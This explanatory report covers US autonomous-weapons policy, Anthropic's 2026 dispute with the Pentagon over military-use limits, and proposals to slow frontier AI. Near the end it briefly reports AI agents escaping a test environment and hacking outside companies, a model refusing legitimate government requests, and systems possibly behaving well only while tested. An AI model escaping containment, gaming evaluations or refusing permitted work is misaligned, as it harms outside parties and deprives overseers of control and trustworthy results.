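The central condition is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States prefers "judgment" to "control" because a person can have one without the other. An operator who approves every strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. Automation can also serve human intentions by taking control away, as when an Air Force system takes over a jet that is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once it is safe. The distinction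 is sensible, and critics of targeting support systems make much the same point about operators who click through a list of targets. But the directive doesn't set a minimum level of judgment, so the decision to launch could be the last one a person makes.

The directive's testing rules are more concrete. The armed services must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an adaptive adversary using countermeasures, and look for unexpected behavior. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. If its software changes, the service must check that its safety features still work. The stated aim is to reduce unintended strikes to "acceptable levels", which the directive distinguishes from the lowest possible risk, because a weapon that never fired would carry the least risk.

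Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that the testing is adequate and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or environment requires a new review.

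Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review but still require testing and legal review. The table shows how the exemptions apply to some examples.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a missile salvo | No | Local defense of people, against objects only |
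| Supervised gun that defends an unmanned boat against drones | No | Defense of a deployed unmanned vehicle, against objects only |
| Autonomous jammer that disables drones without destroying them | No | Non-lethal and non-kinetic, against objects only |
| Supervised gun that guards a base and fires at people | Yes | The defensive exemptions don't cover human targets |
| Munition that searches an area for one model of tank | Yes | Selects its own targets for an attack |

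The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles was new in 2023. It could matter a great deal as fleets of drones grow, because a drone deep in enemy territory may have to defend itself. A weapon approved for that purpose is close to one that attacks. To limit this risk, the directive forbids commanders to use exempt weapons in other ways without specific approval. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

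Outsiders cannot easily judge how well any of this works. Human Rights Watch noted in 2023 that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, and that a Pentagon official had since declined to discuss individual systems. Later that year the department was still not saying whether reviews were taking place, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon may have had no such weapons to review, or it may keep the reviews secret.

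Congress has since required the Pentagon to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). These reports and notices help American legislators, but they do much less to reassure other governments, which can't inspect the weapons and have no say if the United States changes the rules.

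### The 2026 revision and the Autonomous Warfare Command

President Trump ordered such a change on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive. The memorandum tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", but also to make sure their AI systems are reliable and controllable. It keeps commanders accountable for how the systems are used. The revised directive could prioritize either faster adoption or these safeguards.

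Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, thought an update was coming anyway and made sense given how fast the technology is changing (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*). Its effect would depend on its content, which was unknown. Democrats in Congress were more worried. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the department was considering, and told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war.

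A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, because the directive doesn't require a human in the loop. If the official meant only that a human always decides to launch, the assurance is accurate but much weaker.

The deadline passed without a published text. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan Jingjing, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, relayed the Washington Post's finding that the government had not released a new directive by late September. None appears to have come out since, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. By law, the Pentagon must tell the defense committees about any change within 30 days and explain it.

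According to the same report, American and Russian diplomats in Geneva had just removed safeguards from the UN draft, including some that resembled provisions of the 2023 directive. This weakens the argument that national rules make a treaty unnecessary, because other governments have reason to wonder how long the United States will keep safeguards that it will not endorse internationally. In March, after the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had already concluded that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

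A defense bill that a Senate committee approved in June would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment." The bill doesn't define human judgment any more precisely than the Pentagon does. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, the Arms Control Association reported.

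The Pentagon is reorganizing itself around unmanned weapons. On September 30, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. It would put scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters with some of the powers of an armed service. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a November 30 memo called for a nominee for commander by January 7 and a first operating capability by October 1, 2027. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but if it doesn't act, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

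The command's weapons may be less autonomous than its name suggests. The memo describes its mission as building affordable "unmanned capabilities" quickly and in large numbers, and many of those could be remotely piloted. The command will still put pressure on the directive, whose reviews apply however the Pentagon buys a weapon. Getting six signatures on each new design could seem very slow to an organization created to field drones fast. Officials could respond by approving broad families of weapons, using the waiver more often or loosening the rules.

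### Declarations and summits

The United States has also promoted shared, non-binding principles. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at The Hague, based on Pentagon policies. A revised version that November cut the list of practices from twelve to ten and dropped the one on human control over nuclear weapons decisions. The declaration covers all military AI, including targeting support systems, which most treaty proposals leave out. States that endorse it should, for instance, test systems for as long as they are in use, make their methods open to audit by their own defense staff, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also meet to share technical advice, which could help smaller armed forces.

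The declaration bans nothing, provides for no inspections and sets no penalty for ignoring it. China, Russia and India have not endorsed it, so it mostly records agreement among the United States and its allies and partners.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) started at the same time and place, with the Netherlands and South Korea as the main organizers. They include companies and researchers as well as governments, and each has ended with a non-binding text.

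| Document | Who endorsed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel, which attended, and Russia, which was not invited |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by November 2024, including the United States | China, Russia and India |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China and Russia |
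| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine | The United States and China |

The call to action asked for little more than responsible use and further discussion, which helps explain why both the United States and China could sign it. The Seoul blueprint was more specific, for example on human control of nuclear weapons decisions, and China declined to sign it. By 2026 the United States had dropped out too. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes both powers as abandoning the initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare.

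The strongest practical argument the United States has for non-binding rules is that states can agree on them sooner than on a treaty. That argument was easier to accept in 2023, when the United States was recruiting signatories, than in November 2026, nine months after it declined to sign the A Coruña declaration.

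## Limits that AI companies set on military use

Armed forces get their most capable general-purpose AI from a handful of private companies, which can attach conditions to its use. Supporters of such conditions argue that developers know best how their models fail and can refuse a dangerous use years before legislators or diplomats agree on a rule. Opponents answer that elected governments should decide how to use lawful weapons, because voters cannot remove a supplier's chief executive.

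The two views collided in 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes.

### Earlier pledges

In July 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They addressed the call to governments and made no promises about what their own employers would sell.

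In 2018, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let its Maven contract expire, but the program continued with other suppliers. In February 2025, Google deleted the pledge, and its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security.

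OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company dropped those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. By the end of that year it was working with the defense firm Anduril on systems to stop drones.

Google and OpenAI could easily drop these promises because they had made them only to the public, and no customer could enforce them. Anthropic put its limits into the terms that its defense customers had to accept.

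### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, which were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

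Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different kind of reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). (The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.) He objects to mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He argues that such surveillance may be legal only because the law is out of date, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it.

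Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current models are not reliable enough to run them. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but according to Amodei, the Pentagon did not accept.

This second limit is much narrower than the treaty proposals. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. The limit would therefore allow Claude to rank targets for officers to approve, and perhaps to run a drone whose operator has only a veto. The limit also doesn't single out weapons that target people, as the ICRC would. It applies only to Claude, so the Pentagon could still build any autonomous weapon with another developer's software.

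### Why the Pentagon wanted "any lawful use"

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing deploying Claude more widely, on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

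According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who sets them.

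Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He argued that terms stricter than the law would give Anthropic an "operational veto", and that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

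Michael later added that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had said the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it understandably alarmed military planners, since commanders would not want to call a supplier during an attack.

Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of the Pentagon's argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of something the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. This concern is real because staff who have built a model into their planning need to know in advance what it will do, and replacing it can take months.

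But the democratic argument doesn't fully support the Pentagon's position. Anthropic declined to sell certain uses, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. "Any lawful use" also leaves most of the decision to the executive branch, which interprets the law and writes its own weapons directive. Congress is elected too, and it had not decided whether to allow either use. However, nobody elected Anthropic, and a company can drop even a well-justified limit for commercial reasons, as Google did.

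### Ultimatum, blacklist and lawsuits

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. He refused on February 26.

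The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defense. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized his order to contractors. The designation became formal on March 3. On March 4, the day the company received the letter, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

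Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two different laws.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
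| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (September 25) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press". Lin also held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon had produced no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and it later argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose any supplier. Her ruling also covered Trump's order to the other agencies.

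In April, during the war with Iran, the appeals court had refused to suspend the other designation. The military was reportedly still using Claude in that war. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's main ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. It accepted that Anthropic's motives were honorable but held that the 2018 law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said that it has no remote off switch. The judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

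Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions it had announced. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and receiving a designation.

The rulings can coexist because the laws differ, and the majority said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Henderson's reading of the 2018 law seems to fit that law's purpose better. Under the majority's reading, almost any supplier that updates its software and disagrees with the Pentagon about how to use it could count as a security risk. But the terms "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" in the statute give the majority's reading some support.

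As of December 2026, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had apparently not answered by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

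Other parts of the government kept working with the company. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Lin thought this cooperation was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

### The terms OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The Pentagon quickly found alternatives. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reportedly agreed to "all lawful uses" on classified systems a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and published parts of it. Google reportedly followed in April. The table compares their terms as of spring 2026.

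| Company | Basic permission | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (offer refused) | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | No fully autonomous weapons | No mass surveillance |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | May not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance, a clause added days after signing |
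| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for them without "appropriate" human oversight | Not intended for mass surveillance without the same oversight |
| xAI (as reported) | All lawful uses | No published exception | No published exception |

OpenAI's weapons clause looks similar to Anthropic's, but its limits depend on the Pentagon's rules. The Pentagon's 2023 directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so a drone that selects its own targets could satisfy both the directive and the contract. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes to the directive would not loosen the contract.

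OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. It runs the models on cloud servers instead of handing them over, keeps its own safety filters, and assigns staff with security clearances to the work. It argues that a model confined to the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need software on board. This is probably true of a small drone whose signal is jammed, but the argument is less convincing for a weapon with a reliable data link or for headquarters software that assigns targets to many drones at once.

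In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater". Google's reported terms are even weaker, because they give the company no right to veto lawful operations and require it to help adjust its filters when the government asks.

### When a company's limit holds

The strength of a limit depends first on its wording. A company can cite a clause that names a forbidden use, but a clause that forbids only unlawful uses adds almost nothing to the law. Even Anthropic's terms are open to dispute, since neither "mass" surveillance nor taking humans out of the loop "entirely" has a sharp boundary.

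The company also has to find out when a customer breaks the rule. Anthropic could not do this itself, because its government models ran on systems where it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. If an officer had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, Anthropic might have learned of it from news reports. It also could not change the models or shut them down, and Lin described the limits as purely contractual.

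Refusals trained into a model are harder to get around. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. But refusals work poorly for autonomous weapons, because a model asked if an image shows a tank gets the same input whether a person will review its answer or a missile will launch based on it.

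Effective technical limits also create legal trouble for developers. The D.C. Circuit's majority cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, and the occasions when those restrictions had blocked government users, as evidence of a security risk. Under that ruling, the military may treat a developer as a threat if it can enforce its limits, but can ignore any limits the developer cannot enforce.

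Competition weakens any limit that one company sets alone. The Pentagon lost some time and perhaps some quality when it cut off Anthropic, but it did not lose access to advanced AI. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two exceptions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel a developer to drop them. But companies that want the contracts have a reason to agree to work without the exceptions.

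Staff can push for stricter limits because skilled AI researchers are hard to replace. They succeeded at Google in 2018 with a large protest against a small contract, but they have had less success since. Google fired about 50 workers in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, and OpenAI's head of robotics hardware resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. After such criticism, OpenAI strengthened its wording on surveillance but kept the contract. Google signed a deal for classified work even though hundreds of its employees had asked it to refuse.

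The state has the most powerful tools. It has an undisputed right to take its business elsewhere, and for now it can also exclude a supplier from other contractors' defense work, which affects much more of the supplier's business. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designations, and the company told the California court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The government has not used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether the Act lets the government force a developer to remove a safeguard.

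Anthropic never signed away its limit, but the limit's effect is fairly modest. It keeps one company's models out of two uses and has hurt that company badly, while the Pentagon buys from rivals on looser terms. The limit may still be worthwhile if Anthropic is right that its models are too unreliable for the job, and the dispute brought the question to public attention.

### Congress

A law could settle who decides how the military may use AI. It would bind every supplier and the Pentagon, and elected legislators would write it, so the complaint about unelected executives making these decisions would not apply. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would turn versions of both limits into law by requiring human authorization before an autonomous weapon kills and forbidding the Pentagon to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The bill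 would also keep AI from launching nuclear weapons.

The defense bill that a Senate committee approved in June is milder because it would let the Pentagon keep deciding how much human judgment is appropriate. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

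## Proposed conditions for first deploying advanced AI, and the objections

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over what a customer may do with a finished model. Developers, governments and campaigners also argued for much of 2026 about what must happen before a much stronger model is first put to use. Their proposals range from publishing a safety report to stopping development. Several recent proposals cover a model's use inside the company that built it as well as its release.

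Two disclosures that summer help explain the attention to internal use, where a safety check on the day of public release comes too late to prevent an accident. In June, Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and that AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

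### The employees' letter

A week later, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the U.S. government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day. Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 a few days later and named OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

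The letter's signatories wanted governments to have a way to slow AI development before they need it, but the letter doesn't set a condition for deployment. Without such preparation, a government that decided to slow development in an emergency would have no agreed way to measure progress, check on companies or involve other countries. OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying that at some point AI might accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", in a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

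This modesty probably helped the letter attract so many signatures, since people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree that slowing down should be possible. Anthropic had already gone further on June 4, when it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism.

### Amodei's five principles

By September, Anthropic's chief executive was arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On November 30, he outlined legislation based on five principles that would apply to every company that builds frontier models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Stanton (2026) describes the principles in detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

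The first proposed condition is that companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with regulators or independent evaluators.

The second condition is mandatory testing by government agencies or by organizations they license. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, its internal use or even its training. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

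The third would place outside evaluators inside each company with roughly the access an employee has.

The fourth is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement. After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Suppose a developer finishes such a model on March 1. With a 90-day wait, the developer could sell the model as soon as it passed the government's tests, but couldn't use it to help build a successor until May 30. The rule would have to apply to customers too, or a rival developer could buy access during the wait and use the model to improve its own models.

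The fifth principle would limit how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry. In September, Amodei suggested either capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research or banning models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), he now prefers the ban because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh points out that the ban, combined with the power to block training, comes close to requiring a license to train.

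Amodei also wants a federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want complying with it to shield companies from lawsuits.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the speed limit on its own. It waits 14 days after training a model before letting that model do research on improving future ones. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment, though Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

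A California bill would turn the speed limit into law. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 8, according to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors. From April 2027, it would apply to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and has trained a model with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers could devote only a set percentage of their computing power to frontier research, and they would have to wait a set period after last changing a frontier model's weights before using it to automate that research.

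That trigger is much easier to apply than Amodei's because nobody has to decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable. But developers retrain their models often, and even a small update would restart the clock. They might respond by freezing one version for research while updating the version they sell, which would at least give them time to study the frozen one.

### OpenAI's capability limits

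Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They think it is essential to keep building smarter AI, but they want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, developers would agree on a limit and raise it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate for the next step. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

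OpenAI's suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The proposal has no waiting period, no role for government and no means of enforcement, as Parekh notes, so it would bind only the developers that agreed to it, and only for as long as they wanted. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, which suggests that it is willing to make some sacrifices. But the pause was voluntary, so it does not show that OpenAI would stop if others told it to.

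### Calls to halt superintelligence

Others want to pause or prohibit development. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but the leading developers carried on. In October 2025, the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field.

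The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, drafted a treaty the following month. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track advanced chips and restrict some kinds of AI research.

Supporters of a halt argue that tests can't establish that a superintelligent system is safe. A system that understands it is being tested may behave well until it has an opportunity to misbehave, and people might not get a second chance. If that is right, waiting 90 days or passing a government test would mainly provide false reassurance.

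Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His disagreement with advocates of a halt is therefore largely about the burden of proof. They would forbid superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, whereas Amodei would allow development unless a regulator finds an unacceptable risk. Altman and Brockman's proposal is closer to a halt on this point, because each step would first require evidence of safety, but the developers themselves would apparently judge that evidence.

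| Proposal | Who is bound | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody yet | A later decision that AI is advancing too fast | Governments have the tools to slow it |
| Amodei: risk assessment | All frontier developers | Start of training or internal use | Assessment, with disclosure of serious incidents |
| Amodei: testing | All frontier developers | Tests find an unacceptable risk | Government can block release, internal use or training |
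| Amodei: speed limit | All frontier developers | A model is much more capable than earlier ones | A wait before it helps build the next |
| California's SB 27 | Developers above the spending and computing thresholds | Any change to a frontier model's weights | A wait before it automates AI research |
| Altman and Brockman | Developers that agree | Models reach an agreed capability limit | No further step until safeguards are adequate |
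| Halt | All states and developers | Any work to build superintelligence | Prohibition until scientists agree and the public consents |

### Promises and laws already in place

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, made the first broad promise when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would not tolerate. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

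Four more companies later made the promise, and about a dozen of the 20 had published a framework by around the deadline, though xAI's was only a draft. The companies chose their own thresholds and could revise them, so the promise not to deploy a dangerous model was hard to break, and disputes arose over timing instead. In 2025, a group of British legislators accused Google of breaking the promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of the model's safety tests.

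The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. All providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's power to fine providers was due to start in August 2026. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but providers don't need its approval before releasing one.

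LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning models set up for a particular use, and not for the underlying models. A provider could therefore dispute whether its duty to report incidents covers an accident with a model that nobody outside the company has used yet.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering internal use. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, release a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and give the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. All covered developers must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Violations can cost up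 to $1 million each, a small sum for the larger companies, and the law gives California no power to block a model.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The effect of such laws will depend partly on how officials apply them. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

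Congress has not passed a comparable law. In 2025, President Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but the states kept legislating.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had learned on its own to find and exploit hidden security flaws, some of which had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic feared that attackers would use the model to break into systems before anyone could repair them, so the company gave it to defenders first, in an initiative called Project Glasswing, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

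Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners could test Mythos against their own products to look for weaknesses. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to the website mythos.one, Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations and backed the project with $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic never planned to make Mythos generally available. Its stated goal was to learn how to deploy models of the same class safely at scale, according to the software vendor WaveSpeed.

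Two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released two successors. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which passed high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 relaxed some of these safeguards for trusted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them from public access. The public had a Fable model again by September 1, when Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. A less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, went only to vetted organizations.

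This staged release gave a head start to companies that maintain operating systems and browsers, which makes sense because they can repair flaws for billions of people. But the head start lasts only until another developer releases a model with similar abilities, and Anthropic couldn't control when that would happen. Anthropic also chose the first partners, and most of those named were large American companies. A hospital or a small foreign software maker had to hope that somebody else would find and fix the flaws that affected it.

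Splitting one model into public and restricted versions partly solves the problem of when to end a staged release. The public gets most of the model's abilities, while the developer reserves the dangerous ones for people it has vetted. This works only if the public version reliably detects dangerous requests and the developer runs the model on servers it controls.

### Government testing before release

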